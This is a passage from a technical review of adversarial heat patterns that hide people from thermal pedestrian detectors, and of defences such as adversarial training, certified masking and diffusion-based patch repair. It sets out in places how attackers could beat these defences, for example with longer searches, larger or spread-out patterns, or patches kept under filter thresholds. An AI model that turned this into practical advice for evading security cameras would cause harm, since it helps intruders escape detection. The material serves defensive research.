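A gap this wide between the two studies more likely comes from their attacks than from their images. The thermal scenes may be harder to attack, though, because they have six classes and the photographs have twenty. In KGAT's favour, a different attack with 150 steps left YOLOv8 with a score of 71.2, about the same as the ten-step attacks did.

All the methods in the thermal comparison faced the same attacks, so KGAT may well be better than SALC. The absolute score is harder to believe. Under the combined attack, SALC with KGAT fell only from 73.9 to 69.9, whereas the best Faster R-CNN that Li and colleagues trained started at about 70 and fell by more than half.

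### A strong change in one place

Zhao and colleagues ran one test with a physical type of attack. They simulated the insulating patch of Wei and colleagues on stored FLIR images of pedestrians. The attack program selects which of a person's pixels to cover and penalises scattered pixels so that the selected ones form a patch. It limits the patch's area but not how much the grey value changes inside it.

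The test used only people whom YOLOv8 had detected with high confidence, so AP started at 100%. These are the results for the two strongest defences:

| Training | ASR | AP under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SALC | 71.39% | 25.62% |
| SALC with KGAT | 65.63% | 35.61% |

KGAT helped, but adversarial patches still hid about two in three people from the best detector. The attack fits a separate patch to each image, so a real patch would probably hide fewer people.

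The protection is weak because the training never covers changes as large as those a heat pattern makes. Suppose a torso has a grey value of 210 and a patch lowers part of it to 80. That change of 130 levels is about 16 times the 8-level limit used in training. A detector can be reliable on every image within that limit and still fail on this one. The training could even be counterproductive, because a detector that has learned to ignore faint variations has to rely more on strong contrasts, such as the outline of a warm torso against a cool street, which a heat pattern changes.

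According to *LipSSD* (2026), adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack, perturbation limit and loss, and may not carry over to others. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) found the same problem in face recognition. Under a medium-strength patch attack, a model trained against pixel changes of up to 16 levels was right 28.85% of the time, compared with 96.53% for a model trained with optimised rectangles covering part of the face.

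For object detectors the picture is less clear-cut. *PBCAT*, the colour-image method that trains on patches and faint changes together, includes a comparison with training on faint changes alone. The table gives AP for detecting people, with each attack optimised against the detector under test:

| Detector | Attack | Standard training | Faint changes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Patch | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
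| Faster R-CNN | Printed clothing | 0.2 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
| FCOS (one-stage) | Patch | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 |
| FCOS (one-stage) | Printed clothing | 0.0 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| DN-DETR (transformer) | Patch | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 |
| DN-DETR (transformer) | Printed clothing | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.8 |

Training on faint changes helped in four of the six rows, made no difference in one, and lowered FCOS's score by 24 points under the patch attack. It evidently protects some detectors against a patch but not others, so a defender would have to test for this.

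Training on both patches and faint changes gave the best result in every row. A Faster R-CNN trained only on square patches scored 35.4 under the patch attack, slightly worse than with no defence, and adding faint changes raised the score to 72.8. *PBCAT* suggests this is because large, strong patches destroy so much of an object that the detector can't learn from the image, while faint changes can cover the whole image and leave the object recognisable.

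The thermal equivalent would be to train on heat patterns and faint changes together, perhaps with KGAT's weights. Zhao and colleagues used only faint changes in training. Hu and colleagues instead trained YOLOv3 on their own cold patches, which cut the success rate of a newly optimised attack from 86.21% to 36.89%. Their universal pattern is a weaker attack than a patch fitted to each image, so the result can't be compared directly with KGAT's 65.63%. But the drop is large enough to suggest that training on the right kind of attack matters more than weighting the images well.

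### What the lost accuracy costs a user

Replacing standard training with SALC with KGAT lowered YOLOv8's clean mAP50 by 7.7 points on M3FD, 7.7 on KAIST and 5.1 on FLIR ADAS. These are modest losses for adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary models, matching the architecture where possible. The average loss against a matched model ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and the type of attack.

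Bunzel points out that papers on robust models seldom include the score of an ordinary model, so a buyer can't tell whether a clean accuracy of 84% means a loss of 2 points or 10. Zhao and colleagues do include it. Under the combined attack, the detector with KGAT scores 58.1 points higher than the standard one, but on clean images it scores 7.7 points lower. If mAP behaved like a simple average over images, the standard detector would be better overall until about 12% of images were under attack, and few cameras are attacked that often. A guard may still accept the loss, since missing one intruder can matter more than many small errors. However, the combined attack requires access to the image data, and the benefit against a patch is likely to be much smaller.

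When a box must overlap the true one by 75% to count as correct, the detector with KGAT scores higher on clean images than the standard one, 57.5 against 56.3. Its loss at 50% overlap therefore probably comes mostly from objects that the standard detector found but boxed loosely. That loss might hardly matter for a driver-assistance system that needs exact positions, but it would matter to someone watching a fence, for whom a loosely drawn box around a person is still a detection.

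In the thermal tests, SSD with RobustDet and KGAT lost no accuracy on clean images, scoring 71.6 compared with 71.3 for standard training. However, RobustDet is the design that collapsed under smaller attack steps, and even in the thermal tests this version scored only 37.6 under the combined attack. POD, which trains on random squares, also lost no accuracy on clean images.

A SALC user has little reason not to add KGAT, which improved both clean and attacked scores for 4% more training time, provided that the usual order of warmth holds where the camera is installed. For a user starting from a standard detector, a different starting network may reduce the loss in clean score further. Li and colleagues took a network already adversarially trained on a large collection of labelled photographs and trained it as a detector. For Faster R-CNN on colour images, this raised the clean score from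 58.5 to 69.7 and the score under the classification attack from 19.0 to 32.2. Thermal detectors often start from colour models anyway, so this should be easy to try on them.

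## How much protection is left when the attacker adapts?

Someone who wants to get past a retrained detector doesn't have to use a pattern made for the old one. If they can obtain the new detector, or train something similar, they can run the search again. A defence therefore needs two tests: one with the old pattern, optimised against the undefended model, and one with a new pattern, optimised against the defended model. If θ₀ stands for the undefended model, θ₁ for the defended one and p(θ) for the best pattern against a given model, the tests measure

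$$\mathrm{ASR}_{old}=\mathrm{ASR}\big(\theta_1,\,p(\theta_0)\big),\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{new}=\mathrm{ASR}\big(\theta_1,\,p(\theta_1)\big)$$

With a perfect search, the new pattern can't do worse than the old one, because the attacker could keep the old one. If the new pattern does worse, the search has failed and the test needs a stronger search. Real searches always miss something, so the second figure is only a minimum for what a more patient attacker could achieve.

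Research on colour images shows why the second test matters. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* found that simple attacks with full access to the model easily broke most of the defences available at the time. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2022) cites several more defences that looked sound until other researchers attacked them adaptively.

Intruders often won't have the detector's parameters, and in those cases the old-pattern test reflects the likelier threat. But an attacker can buy the same product or train a copy with a published method, and doesn't need the defender's images. When Hu and colleagues optimised a UPPA pattern on FLIR images, it hid an average of 49% of people from YOLOv3 on four other datasets, compared with 54% for patterns optimised on each of those datasets.

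### Old and new patterns on the same model

Two infrared studies from 2026 report both tests. The table adds the colour-image experiment by Lee and colleagues for comparison. The last column gives the share of the apparent improvement that disappeared when the researchers reran the attack.

| Attack and model | ASR, no defence | ASR, old pattern | ASR, new pattern | Improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
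| UPPA, thermal detector (YOLOv3) | 86.21% | 28.16% | 36.89% | 15% |
| Universal patch, infrared vision-language model | 94.33% | 15.33% | 78.00% | 79% |
| Colour patches, YOLOv5 (Lee and colleagues) | 62.1% | 16.2% | 58.8% | 93% |

The vision-language model was the least safe of the three against a new pattern, although a test using only old patterns would have ranked it the safest.

In the UPPA test, Hu and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 on MFNet, the dataset with cluttered backgrounds, with five attacked images for every clean one. This is the most encouraging adaptive test of a thermal detector against a universal pattern, because the new pattern hid fewer than half as many people from the retrained detector as the original had hidden from the undefended one. The difference between the old and new patterns against the retrained detector could even be chance, since their success rates would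 fit 29 and 38 people out of 103.

However, Hu and colleagues don't report the retrained detector's clean accuracy. This matters because their ASR counts only people whom the detector finds without the pattern. Suppose a retrained detector finds 80 out of 100 people in clean images, and a pattern hides 30 of those 80. The ASR is 37.5%, but the detector misses half of the people wearing the pattern.

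*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* runs its defence test on OpenAI's CLIP, which is used as a classifier, not a detector. CLIP compares an image with the names of 80 kinds of object and picks the best match, and the attack succeeds if CLIP picks anything other than "person" for an image of a person. Most of the images were synthetic infrared versions of colour photographs. CLIP was the most vulnerable of the four models attacked. The same type of patch fooled the most resistant one, Meta-CLIP, only 34.33% of the time without any defence.

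They also froze the main network and trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory. The attacked training images showed the patch randomly shifted and distorted. The model evidently learned to resist patches like that one, but a new search found other patches that still worked. The researchers conclude that defence tests should include both known and newly optimised patches.

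### Earlier tests with one figure

Older studies usually report a single success rate after training, and it isn't always clear which pattern they used. In 2023 Wei and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the success rate of their insulating patch from 93.6% to 64.6%. They don't say whether they optimised the patches again. They may have, because they also tried adding random noise, a defence designed to confuse an attacker who is querying the protected model. Testing that defence makes most sense if they reran the attack each time, but this is far from proof.

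The type of training is a bigger problem. Wei and colleagues cite an early method that trains on faint changes to every pixel, and Strack and colleagues point out that nobody had tested this patch against a defence designed for patches. Later results were similar. When Zhao and colleagues used the same family of patches to attack detectors trained on faint changes, about two-thirds of the people remained hidden. The 64.6% therefore shows what the wrong training achieves, but it is weak evidence of how well a detector could do after training on insulating patches.

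*Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (2024) retrained YOLOv3 on more relevant images, five with the attack's own grid patterns for every clean one. The attack's success rate fell from 80.00% to 22.40%, and the retrained detector had an AP of 90.00% on the test set. Again, it is unclear whether the 22.40% was measured on old or new patterns. Given the result for the vision-language model, this figure can't count as evidence of protection against an adaptive attacker.

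Hu and colleagues tested a defense against an adaptive version of AdvIB, the attack with hot and cold blocks. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 on images with randomly placed blocks, then ran the attack's search against the new detector. Fine-tuning lowered the ASR from 49.2% to 14.9% and raised the AP under attack from 39.8% to 80.7%. The new detector had an AP of 95.4% on clean test images, so it had not become resistant by missing more people in general.

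This supports training on random patterns, as in POD. But the attack was weak to begin with, hiding fewer than half of the people from an undefended detector. The training made the attack succeed less often and also raised the average number of queries (checks of the detector's scores) it needed per image from 472.8 to 901.6. Without results for a larger query budget, we can't tell how many of the failed attacks would eventually have succeeded.

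### Training on one family of shapes

*Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) describes attacks made of lines, triangles or ellipses. Its defence was to fine-tune YOLOv3 on random lines, triangles and ellipses, with three attacked images for every clean one. This made all three attacks much less successful, though they still worked on some people.

This seems to contradict the Fourier-shape study by Yong and colleagues, in which similar training failed to stop a new attack. But their attacker could use any smooth closed outline, while the attacker in the 2024 study was limited to the kinds of shapes the detector had seen in training.

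Attacks are more effective when they can use more complicated outlines. Yong and colleagues build each outline from waves of increasing frequency, so adding waves allows finer bends. With frequencies up to three, the attack lowered the undefended detector's confidence by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was 0.72 with frequencies up to six and 0.78 with frequencies up to ten. A training set of simple shapes therefore probably leaves out many of the most harmful outlines.

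Training on optimised outlines worked better, but Yong and colleagues plot the results only as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with other studies. They also don't report the retrained detectors' scores on clean images. After the extra training, their attack was still stronger than the three older shape-based attacks at every confidence threshold.

The better training set came from the same method as the attack, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the attacker switched to several separate cold blocks or to a coat covered in small squares. Defenders should train on the widest range of patterns that real materials allow, and test with at least one kind left out of training.

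### Why did new patterns help so much more in one study?

New patterns undid 79% of the improvement in the vision-language model but only 15% in the UPPA study. One obvious difference is that Hu and colleagues retrained a detector for a single task, while the vision-language team adjusted a few added weights around a frozen general-purpose network. If the weakness lay in the frozen part, the added weights may have blocked one way of exploiting it but not others.

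The variety of possible patterns doesn't explain the gap, because the attack with fewer arrangements to choose from recovered much more of its success. UPPA's six-by-six grid allows 2³⁶ arrangements of cold cells, about 69 billion. The patch for the vision-language model uses a five-by-five grid, which allows only 2²⁵, about 34 million. Both designs also let the edges curve.

The number of different patterns in training may matter more. A model learns much less from random distortions of one patch than from patterns with many different layouts. Hu and colleagues don't say how many UPPA patterns they trained on, so their result doesn't show whether the number matters more. Lee and colleagues trained on 50 patches and their model still lost nearly all of the improvement, but a colour patch can vary in far more ways than a heat pattern.

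Search effort could also explain much of the difference. With 50 candidates and ten rounds, UPPA's search tests about 550 patterns. The search against the vision-language model used the same number of candidates but ran for 100 rounds, so it tested about 5,000. It also had access to the model's internal numerical representation of an image, which gives more guidance than the confidence scores UPPA uses.

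There is good evidence that UPPA's short search misses strong patterns. Hu and colleagues optimised a pattern for YOLOX on LLVIP, the collection of night scenes, and it hid 53.47% of people. A pattern optimised for the same detector on FLIR images hid 94.29% of people on LLVIP. A thorough search on LLVIP should have found a pattern at least about as effective. The search minimises average confidence rather than the number of people above the threshold, but that seems unlikely to explain a 41-point gap.

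An attacker can also change the pattern's size. Each side of UPPA's default pattern is a quarter of the person's height. With sides of one-third and a slightly finer grid, its ASR against the undefended detector rose from 62.42% to 78.34% on FLIR images. Hu and colleagues don't report trying a larger pattern on the retrained detector. For both reasons, a determined attacker would probably hide more than 36.89% of people from the retrained detector.

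In the vision-language study, a poor search would have made even an undefended model look fairly robust. The full attack succeeded 94.33% of the time. Against the same model and with the same type of patch, the rate fell to 76.00% with a more basic version of the optimiser, and to 35.00% without the part of the objective that pushes an image's internal representation away from those of ordinary people.

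No study has varied these factors one at a time. The easiest experiment would be to rerun UPPA's search on its retrained detector for 100 rounds instead of ten. If the ASR stayed near 37%, training on heat patterns would look like a real defence for detectors. If it climbed towards 80%, the difference between the two studies' results would mostly be due to how long each team searched.

### What a convincing test would report

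Nearly all the evidence on adaptive attacks comes from papers that introduce a new attack and try a few defences at the end. Chengyin Hu is the first author of three of these papers, the AdvIB, UPPA and vision-language studies. Researchers promoting an attack have little reason to hide its successes, which makes the low UPPA figure more believable. But because their main result is the attack on undefended models, they gain little from spending weeks tuning it against a defended one.

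A paper that proposes a defence should meet a higher standard. It would need to report at least the following:

- The clean score before and after training, and the share of all people missed under attack, including those the detector misses anyway.
- The success rate on the defended detector for the old pattern, a new pattern, a random arrangement of the same material and a plain cover.
- What the attacker could see and how many patterns the search tried, with a curve of success against effort. If the curve is still rising at the end, the search was too short.
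- The worst result from several searches with different starting points, and results for a kind of pattern that was absent from training.
- Separate images for designing and testing the pattern, with the number of different people in the test set.

The results should also cover a range of confidence thresholds. Yong and colleagues argue for this because operators lower the threshold when they fear missing someone and raise it when false alarms become a nuisance. A defence's score could depend on the threshold as much as the older shape-based attacks' scores did. Yong and colleagues also recommend reporting AP.

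Finally, adaptive attacks should be tested on patterns that someone wears. All the adaptive tests here used stored images, and none of the teams describes making a pattern optimised against a defended model and filming it. Real cloth and weather usually weaken an attack, so such a trial might favour the defender.

### Guarantees against every pattern

An adaptive test can try only some of the possible patterns. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can make the model fail on a given image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) explains that researchers develop certified defences mainly because adaptive attackers found weaknesses in other defences.

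Most recent methods use masks. Suppose x is a clean image, x_p is the same image with a patch on it, and m is a mask large enough to cover the whole patch. If ⊙ m means blanking out everything under the mask, then

$$x_p \odot m \;=\; x \odot m$$

The masked image doesn't contain the patch, so it is the same whatever pattern the attacker chose. A detector that can find the person in that image will therefore find them whichever pattern is used.

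The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so *ObjectSeeker* (2022) runs an ordinary detector on many copies of the image, each masked differently, and combines the resulting boxes. To certify one person in one image, a program checks, for every permitted patch position, whether some mask removes the patch and leaves enough of the person for the detector to find. If every position passes, no patch of that size can hide the person, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The earlier *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) offered weaker protection, an alarm when a patch seems to have hidden an object.

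According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), *ObjectSeeker* raised the share of objects with a guarantee by 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier methods and lowered clean performance by only about 1%. But running the detector on many copies takes extra time, which matters for live video.

Nobody appears to have shown a certified guarantee on a thermal detector. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tests classifiers on traffic signs and ordinary photographs. *MRCert* (2026) develops a related masking method that recovers a classifier's correct answer by checking whether the answer stays the same under a second mask. *MMCert* (2024) covers systems with two sensors, which is closer to the way many thermal cameras are used, but its road-scene test pairs colour images with depth data instead of thermal images.

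The masking method should in principle work on thermal images, but one obstacle is the size of the patterns. Masking a single patch on the chest leaves the head and legs visible, but masking an entire patterned coat leaves very little for the detector to find, so the method would not guarantee that the wearer is detected. In the 2025 tests on photographs, the certified accuracy of one masking method fell sharply as patches grew.

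The second obstacle is the camera's automatic contrast. The proof holds only if the patch leaves every pixel outside it unchanged, but a very hot or cold patch can shift the grey values of the whole frame. The two masked images then differ, and the guarantee fails even if the mask covers the patch completely. A defender could avoid this by giving the detector readings on a fixed temperature scale. Some hardware already supports this. Strack and colleagues note that the camera behind the FLIR images ran in "T-linear" mode, in which the output rises in proportion to temperature.

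## Can the pattern be removed before the detector runs?

An owner who can't retrain a detector, perhaps because it came inside a closed product, can still alter the images that reach it. If h is the repair step, it should satisfy

$$f_\theta\big(h(A(p,x))\big)\approx f_\theta(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_\theta\big(h(x)\big)\approx f_\theta(x)$$

After the pattern is removed, the detector must find the same people it would have found if the pattern had never been there. The repair must also leave images without a pattern undamaged, which is important in everyday use because nearly all images contain no pattern.

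### Smoothing, noise and compression

The simplest repairs apply the same operation to the whole image. Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with an average or median of its neighbours, which removes specks and fine grain. But a piece of insulation has almost the same grey value throughout, so smoothing barely changes its interior. Suppose a patch of 30 by 30 pixels has a uniform grey value of 80 on a torso with a value of 210. Averaging over a window of 3 by 3 pixels alters only the patch's outermost ring and leaves 87% of its pixels unchanged.

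In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that smoothing lowered the success rate of their insulating patch only from 93.6% to 85.6%, while adding random noise lowered it to 78.8%. Even these drops may overstate how well the defences work, because the attacker's search stops once the patch is small enough and the detector's confidence is below the threshold. Many patches therefore probably only just work, and almost any disturbance could raise some scores back above the threshold. The paper doesn't report how well the detector performs on smoothed or noisy images without the patch.

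Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, tried five simple repairs on 128 thermal images from LLVIP. They attacked the images with the insulating patch and with a patch designed to fool colour and thermal cameras together. These are the attack success rates (ASR):

| Repair | YOLOv3, insulating patch | YOLOv3, two-camera patch | Faster R-CNN, insulating patch | Faster R-CNN, two-camera patch |
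|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 89.1% | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| Masking pixels | 82.0% | 78.1% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| Fewer grey levels | 82.8% | 70.3% | 82.8% | 71.9% |
| JPEG compression | 83.6% | 62.5% | 85.9% | 74.2% |
| Spatial smoothing | 83.6% | 78.9% | 85.9% | 75.0% |
| Total variation minimisation | 73.4% | 50.0% | 47.7% | 47.7% |

Most of the repairs barely affected the insulating patch. The two-camera patch was easier to disturb on YOLOv3, which fits Yong and colleagues' finding that the patch's success depends heavily on the confidence threshold. Total variation minimisation, which minimises differences between neighbouring pixels while keeping the image close to the original, worked best. But it also made YOLOv3 miss 10.2% of people who wore no patch.

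### Why most patch finders need fine detail

Better repairs for colour images first locate the patch and then treat only that area. They can do so because a printed patch, optimised pixel by pixel, is usually a dense, high-contrast texture. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) marks areas with steep changes between neighbouring pixels. Jedi, a method from 2023, marks areas of high entropy, a measure of how varied the grey values in a window are:

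$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

where p_k is the share of the window's pixels with grey level k. A window with all 256 levels in equal shares scores 8 bits. A window inside a uniform sheet of insulation scores 0, and one that straddles the sheet's edge, half on uniform insulation and half on uniform cloth, scores 1. An entropy finder would therefore pass over the insulation and might mark foliage or brickwork instead.

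Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, extend the search to coarser patterns. Their program uses wavelets, which here amount to differences between neighbouring blocks of pixels. At level i the blocks are 2^(i−1) pixels wide, so three levels compare blocks of one, two and four pixels. The program combines the horizontal, vertical and diagonal differences D into one strength,

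$$F_i=\sqrt{(D_i^h)^2+(D_i^v)^2+(D_i^d)^2}$$

averages it over a 3-by-3 neighbourhood, and flags places where the result exceeds 2^(i−1)θ. The threshold θ is 0.17 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The program then blurs the flagged areas and passes the image to a detector that has had adversarial training against faint changes.

On colour photographs, this combination kept Faster R-CNN's AP at 88.00% under the strongest of three adaptive patch attacks, compared with 55.46% for adversarial training alone. The experiments used photographs, rendered people in patterned clothes and videos of printed clothing, all in visible light, so they do not show whether the combination works against heat patterns.

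The principle probably won't apply to a single sheet of insulation. One of the adaptive attacks kept every pixel of the patch within a range of 0.17, about 43 grey levels, so that the patch's texture would not trigger the filter. Without adversarial training, the detector's AP fell to 58.78%. A sheet of one material stays within that range without any effort from the attacker.

Zhang and colleagues rely on adversarial training to handle patterns with weak wavelet differences. They argue that such a pattern must be a small change to the pixels, which the training covers. But they prove only the converse, that if no pixel changes by more than ε, the differences at level i are at most 2^i ε. A flat cold patch has no differences inside its edges and can still darken every pixel it covers by 130 levels.

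The edges of the patch produce a response, but so does the outline of a warm person on a cold street. After the averaging, a straight edge needs a contrast of about 130 grey levels to exceed the threshold. A person's outline can easily have more contrast than that, so the program might blur the person's shape and leave the patch unchanged.

The method is more likely to work against the aerogel clothing and the coat covered in small squares, which have edges every few pixels when the wearer is at the right distance. Ordinary clothes show little texture in thermal images, so a defender could also lower the threshold.

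### Filling in a patch whose place is known

Some repairs treat the patch as damage to the picture. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, compared it to a watermark that the attacker has stamped on the image. In the version Hayes calls non-blind, the program knows where the patch is. It fills in the hole from the rim inwards, estimating each missing pixel u from the known pixels v around it:

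$$I(u)=\frac{\sum_v w(u,v)\,\big[I(v)+\nabla I(v)\cdot(u-v)\big]}{\sum_v w(u,v)}$$

Here I is the grey value, ∇I is its slope and w is a weight for each neighbour.

The blind version has to find the patch, so it computes which pixels most influence the model's answer and blacks out dense clusters of them. On a clean image, as *Local Gradients Smoothing* points out, the most influential pixels belong to the real object, so blacking them out can erase what the model should recognise. In Hayes's tests on colour photographs, the blind version made the model misclassify 12% of clean images. Blacking out is also a poor choice for thermal images, where a black area looks like a cold object. If the program blacks out a cold patch on a person, the detector still receives an image with a cold patch on that person.

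Two infrared attack studies from 2026 tested repairs based on this work:

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, place unknown | ASR, place known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal patch, infrared vision-language model | 94.33% | 45.33% | 24.67% |
| UPPA, YOLOv3 | 86.21% | not tested | 66.09% |

In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, the patch fooled the model almost twice as often when the repair program had to find it than when the program was given its location. Having to search reduced the benefit of repair by about 30%, which is substantial, but the program must still have found the patch in many images. Even after a repair in the right place, a quarter of the images fooled the model, so finding the patch isn't the only difficulty.

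The UPPA result concerns only the filling-in step. Hu and colleagues describe their repair as non-blind, which in Hayes's terms means that the program had the adversarial pattern's location, yet the attack kept about three-quarters of its success. They suggest that the filling damages the body's heat pattern or fails to restore it.

The shape of the patches may explain why one repair worked so much better than the other. The patch for the vision-language model consists of thin curved lines, while UPPA uses solid blocks. On a person 120 pixels tall, the lines would be about one pixel wide and each block about five, and neighbouring blocks merge into larger areas. A program that fills only the lines can copy warm cloth from either side, but with a solid block it has to estimate the middle. In Hayes's tests with a known patch location, the repair restored the right answer for 99% of images when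 the patch covered 2% of the picture, but only 69% when it covered a quarter.

Filling in also can't undo any shift that the patch has caused in the camera's automatic contrast.

An attacker who knows about the finder can spread the pattern out to evade it. When Hayes allowed the altered pixels, still 2% of the image, to be anywhere in the image, the blind repair's success fell from 98.0% to 4.6%. Insulating squares that cover a whole coat are already spread out.

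### Repair with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, which lets it produce realistic pictures from noise alone. An earlier defence, DiffPure, adds noise to the whole attacked image and then uses the model to remove the noise, in the hope that this also removes the attack. This fails for patches because a little noise leaves the patch in place, and enough noise to destroy the patch also destroys the rest of the scene.

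DIFFender uses that persistence to find the patch. It adds moderate noise to the image and has a diffusion model predict the clean image twice, once guided by a text prompt and once by an empty one. The two predictions match over most of the image but differ where the patch is. DIFFender averages the difference over three rounds, turns it into a mask and widens the mask slightly. The same diffusion model then fills in the masked area.

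The prompts are strings of numbers rather than ordinary words, and the program tunes them on eight attacked images. The finder therefore relies on the patch looking out of place to a model given a few examples, not on fine texture.

The version for colour images worked badly on thermal ones, partly because the diffusion model had seen few of them and could paint colour-photograph content into the hole. Wei and colleagues used ten thermal images to teach it an extra "word" for the infrared style. They also added training terms that penalise uneven temperature and badly restored edges. The table shows the share of people that YOLOv3 missed on the 128 LLVIP images:

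| Version | No patch | Insulating patch | Two-camera patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.0% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| DIFFender for colour images | 42.2% | 47.7% | 24.2% |
| Infrared version without the extra "word" | 22.7% | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| Infrared version without the extra training terms | 25.0% | 28.9% | 24.2% |
| Full infrared version | 7.0% | 14.8% | 10.2% |

The full version was far better than any of the simple repairs. It also lowered the ASR against Faster R-CNN from 86.7% to 17.2% for the insulating patch and from 78.1% to 19.5% for the other. But both patches are irregular shapes of a single grey level, so the results don't show how the full version would handle a patterned coat. In colour tests, accuracy fell from 88.3% with a patch covering 5% of the image to 56.6% with one covering 15%.

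Wei and colleagues also filmed people wearing the two-camera patch:

| YOLOv3, ASR | Front | 15° | 30° | Varied distance | Varied posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 76.6% | 65.6% | 53.9% | 69.5% | 63.3% |
| DIFFender | 19.5% | 24.2% | 28.9% | 18.8% | 21.1% |

This is rare physical evidence for a thermal defence. Oddly, detection on the repaired images was worst at 30 degrees, where the patch was weakest. The repair may have damaged some of those images, but there are no results for people filmed without a patch.

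The thermal tests describe no adaptive attack, so these figures may hold only for patches designed against the unprotected detector. For colour images, *DIFFender* (2023) found that simple methods such as JPEG compression and smoothing lost much of their accuracy when the attacker took them into account. Under two adaptive attacks, an image classifier with DIFFender kept 88.3% and 71.9% of its correct answers, compared with 0.4% and 15.2% with JPEG compression. DIFFender was less effective against natural-looking stickers, raising accuracy only from 39.8% to 53.5%. The thermal equivalent of such a sticker might be a cold patch shaped like a shoulder bag.

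### Ordinary cool objects

Ordinary bags and clothing can put a dark shape on a warm torso, much as an insulating patch does. A shoulder bag hangs away from the body and stays close to air temperature, wet clothing cools as the water evaporates, and bare metallic strips on a reflective vest can mirror a cold sky. The thermal repair tests include no separate results for people wearing or carrying such items, so how often they would trigger a repair is unknown.

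A false alarm may do no harm. If the program replaces a rucksack with plausible warm cloth, the detector should still find the person. But the detector could miss the person if the program blurs their outline or paints empty street over them. A diffusion model might also paint a person who isn't there, an error the ASR would not measure.

The full infrared DIFFender made YOLOv3 miss 7.0% of people who wore no patch, even though the test used only people the detector had found with high confidence. At that rate, DIFFender would lower the total number of missed people only if more than about 9% of people wore an insulating patch.

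A defender can avoid most of these losses by running the detector on both the original and the repaired image and keeping the boxes from each. Zhang and colleagues do something similar, merging boxes from the unaltered image and three blurred versions. Their AP for people did not fall on the clean photographs in their main test set, but on COCO, a general collection of photographs, an average score that includes stricter overlap rules fell from 0.374 to 0.349. Combining boxes this way also produces more false boxes and takes more computing. POD's "patch" class marks a pattern without erasing anything, so it avoids bad repairs.

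### Time added to each frame

At 30 frames a second, a system has 33 milliseconds for each image. Hayes's repair took about 6 milliseconds for a small patch in a known place and 30 for one covering a quarter of the image. Finding the patch as well usually took 200 to 400 milliseconds. Newer hardware would be faster, but the search would still take most of the time.

The spectral method runs the detector four times per frame. DIFFender needs about six passes through a large diffusion network to look for a patch and, if it finds one, a full series of denoising steps to fill it in. Wei and colleagues don't report its running time in milliseconds. They expect the slow filling step to be rare because few images contain an attack, but on a busy street, rucksacks mistaken for patches could trigger it constantly.

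A fixed camera doesn't have to repair every frame. Someone walking up to a fence is usually in view for several seconds, so repairing one frame a second could be enough, but a car's emergency braking system can't wait that long between frames.

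## Does protection hold when temperature and weather change?

Much of the evidence on defences comes from cool or mild weather. FLIR ADAS, the dataset most often used in this research, shows streets and highways in Santa Barbara, California, between November and May. Security cameras work all year, and in August the road may be hotter than the people walking on it. That changes what a heat pattern looks like and how well the detector works even without an attack.

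### One patch against three backgrounds

Suppose a person's clothing has a surface temperature of 28 °C and a patch on it is at 24 °C. Both have an emissivity close to 1, so they look about as warm as they are. The table gives the contrasts in degrees:

| Background | Clothing minus background | Patch minus background | Patch minus clothing | Grey levels between patch and clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
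| 10 °C | +18 | +14 | −4 | 57 |
| 24 °C | +4 | 0 | −4 | 255 |
| 35 °C | −7 | −11 | −4 | 93 |

Against the cool street, the patch is a slightly dimmer area on a bright figure. At 24 °C the patch matches the background, so the person seems to have a hole in them. At 35 °C the whole person is darker than the street, and the patch is their darkest part.

The last column assumes a simple contrast stretch with nothing else in the frame, but other objects usually widen the temperature range. If every frame ran from 5 to 35 °C, the patch would be 34 levels darker than the clothing in all three cases. When a hot lorry drives into view, the same patch may therefore appear much fainter or stronger to a detector trained on patches of one brightness.

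A fixed temperature scale would remove this effect. On a scale from −20 to 60 °C, a difference of 4 degrees is always 13 grey levels, so the contrast is steady but faint. Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2023) note in *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* that cameras with absolute temperature readings cost much more than ordinary ones and can suppress detail in scenes of nearly uniform temperature.

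### How weather changes the pattern itself

Clothing doesn't stay at 28 °C in all weathers. Heat flows from the skin through the cloth to the air, and sunlight adds heat at the surface. When these flows balance, the outer surface settles at

$$T_{surface} = T_{air} + f\,(T_{skin}-T_{air}) + (1-f)\,\frac{\alpha G}{h}$$

Here f is the share of the temperature difference between skin and air that still shows on the outside, so more insulation means a smaller f. As before, αG is the sunlight absorbed per square metre. The surface loses h watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the air, about 10 when there is little wind. The table assumes skin at 33 °C, with f = 0.5 for plain cloth and 0.2 for cloth with insulation:

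| Weather | Plain cloth | Insulated cloth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C, shade | 21.5 °C | 14.6 °C | −6.9 |
| 20 °C, shade | 26.5 °C | 22.6 °C | −3.9 |
| 30 °C, shade | 31.5 °C | 30.6 °C | −0.9 |
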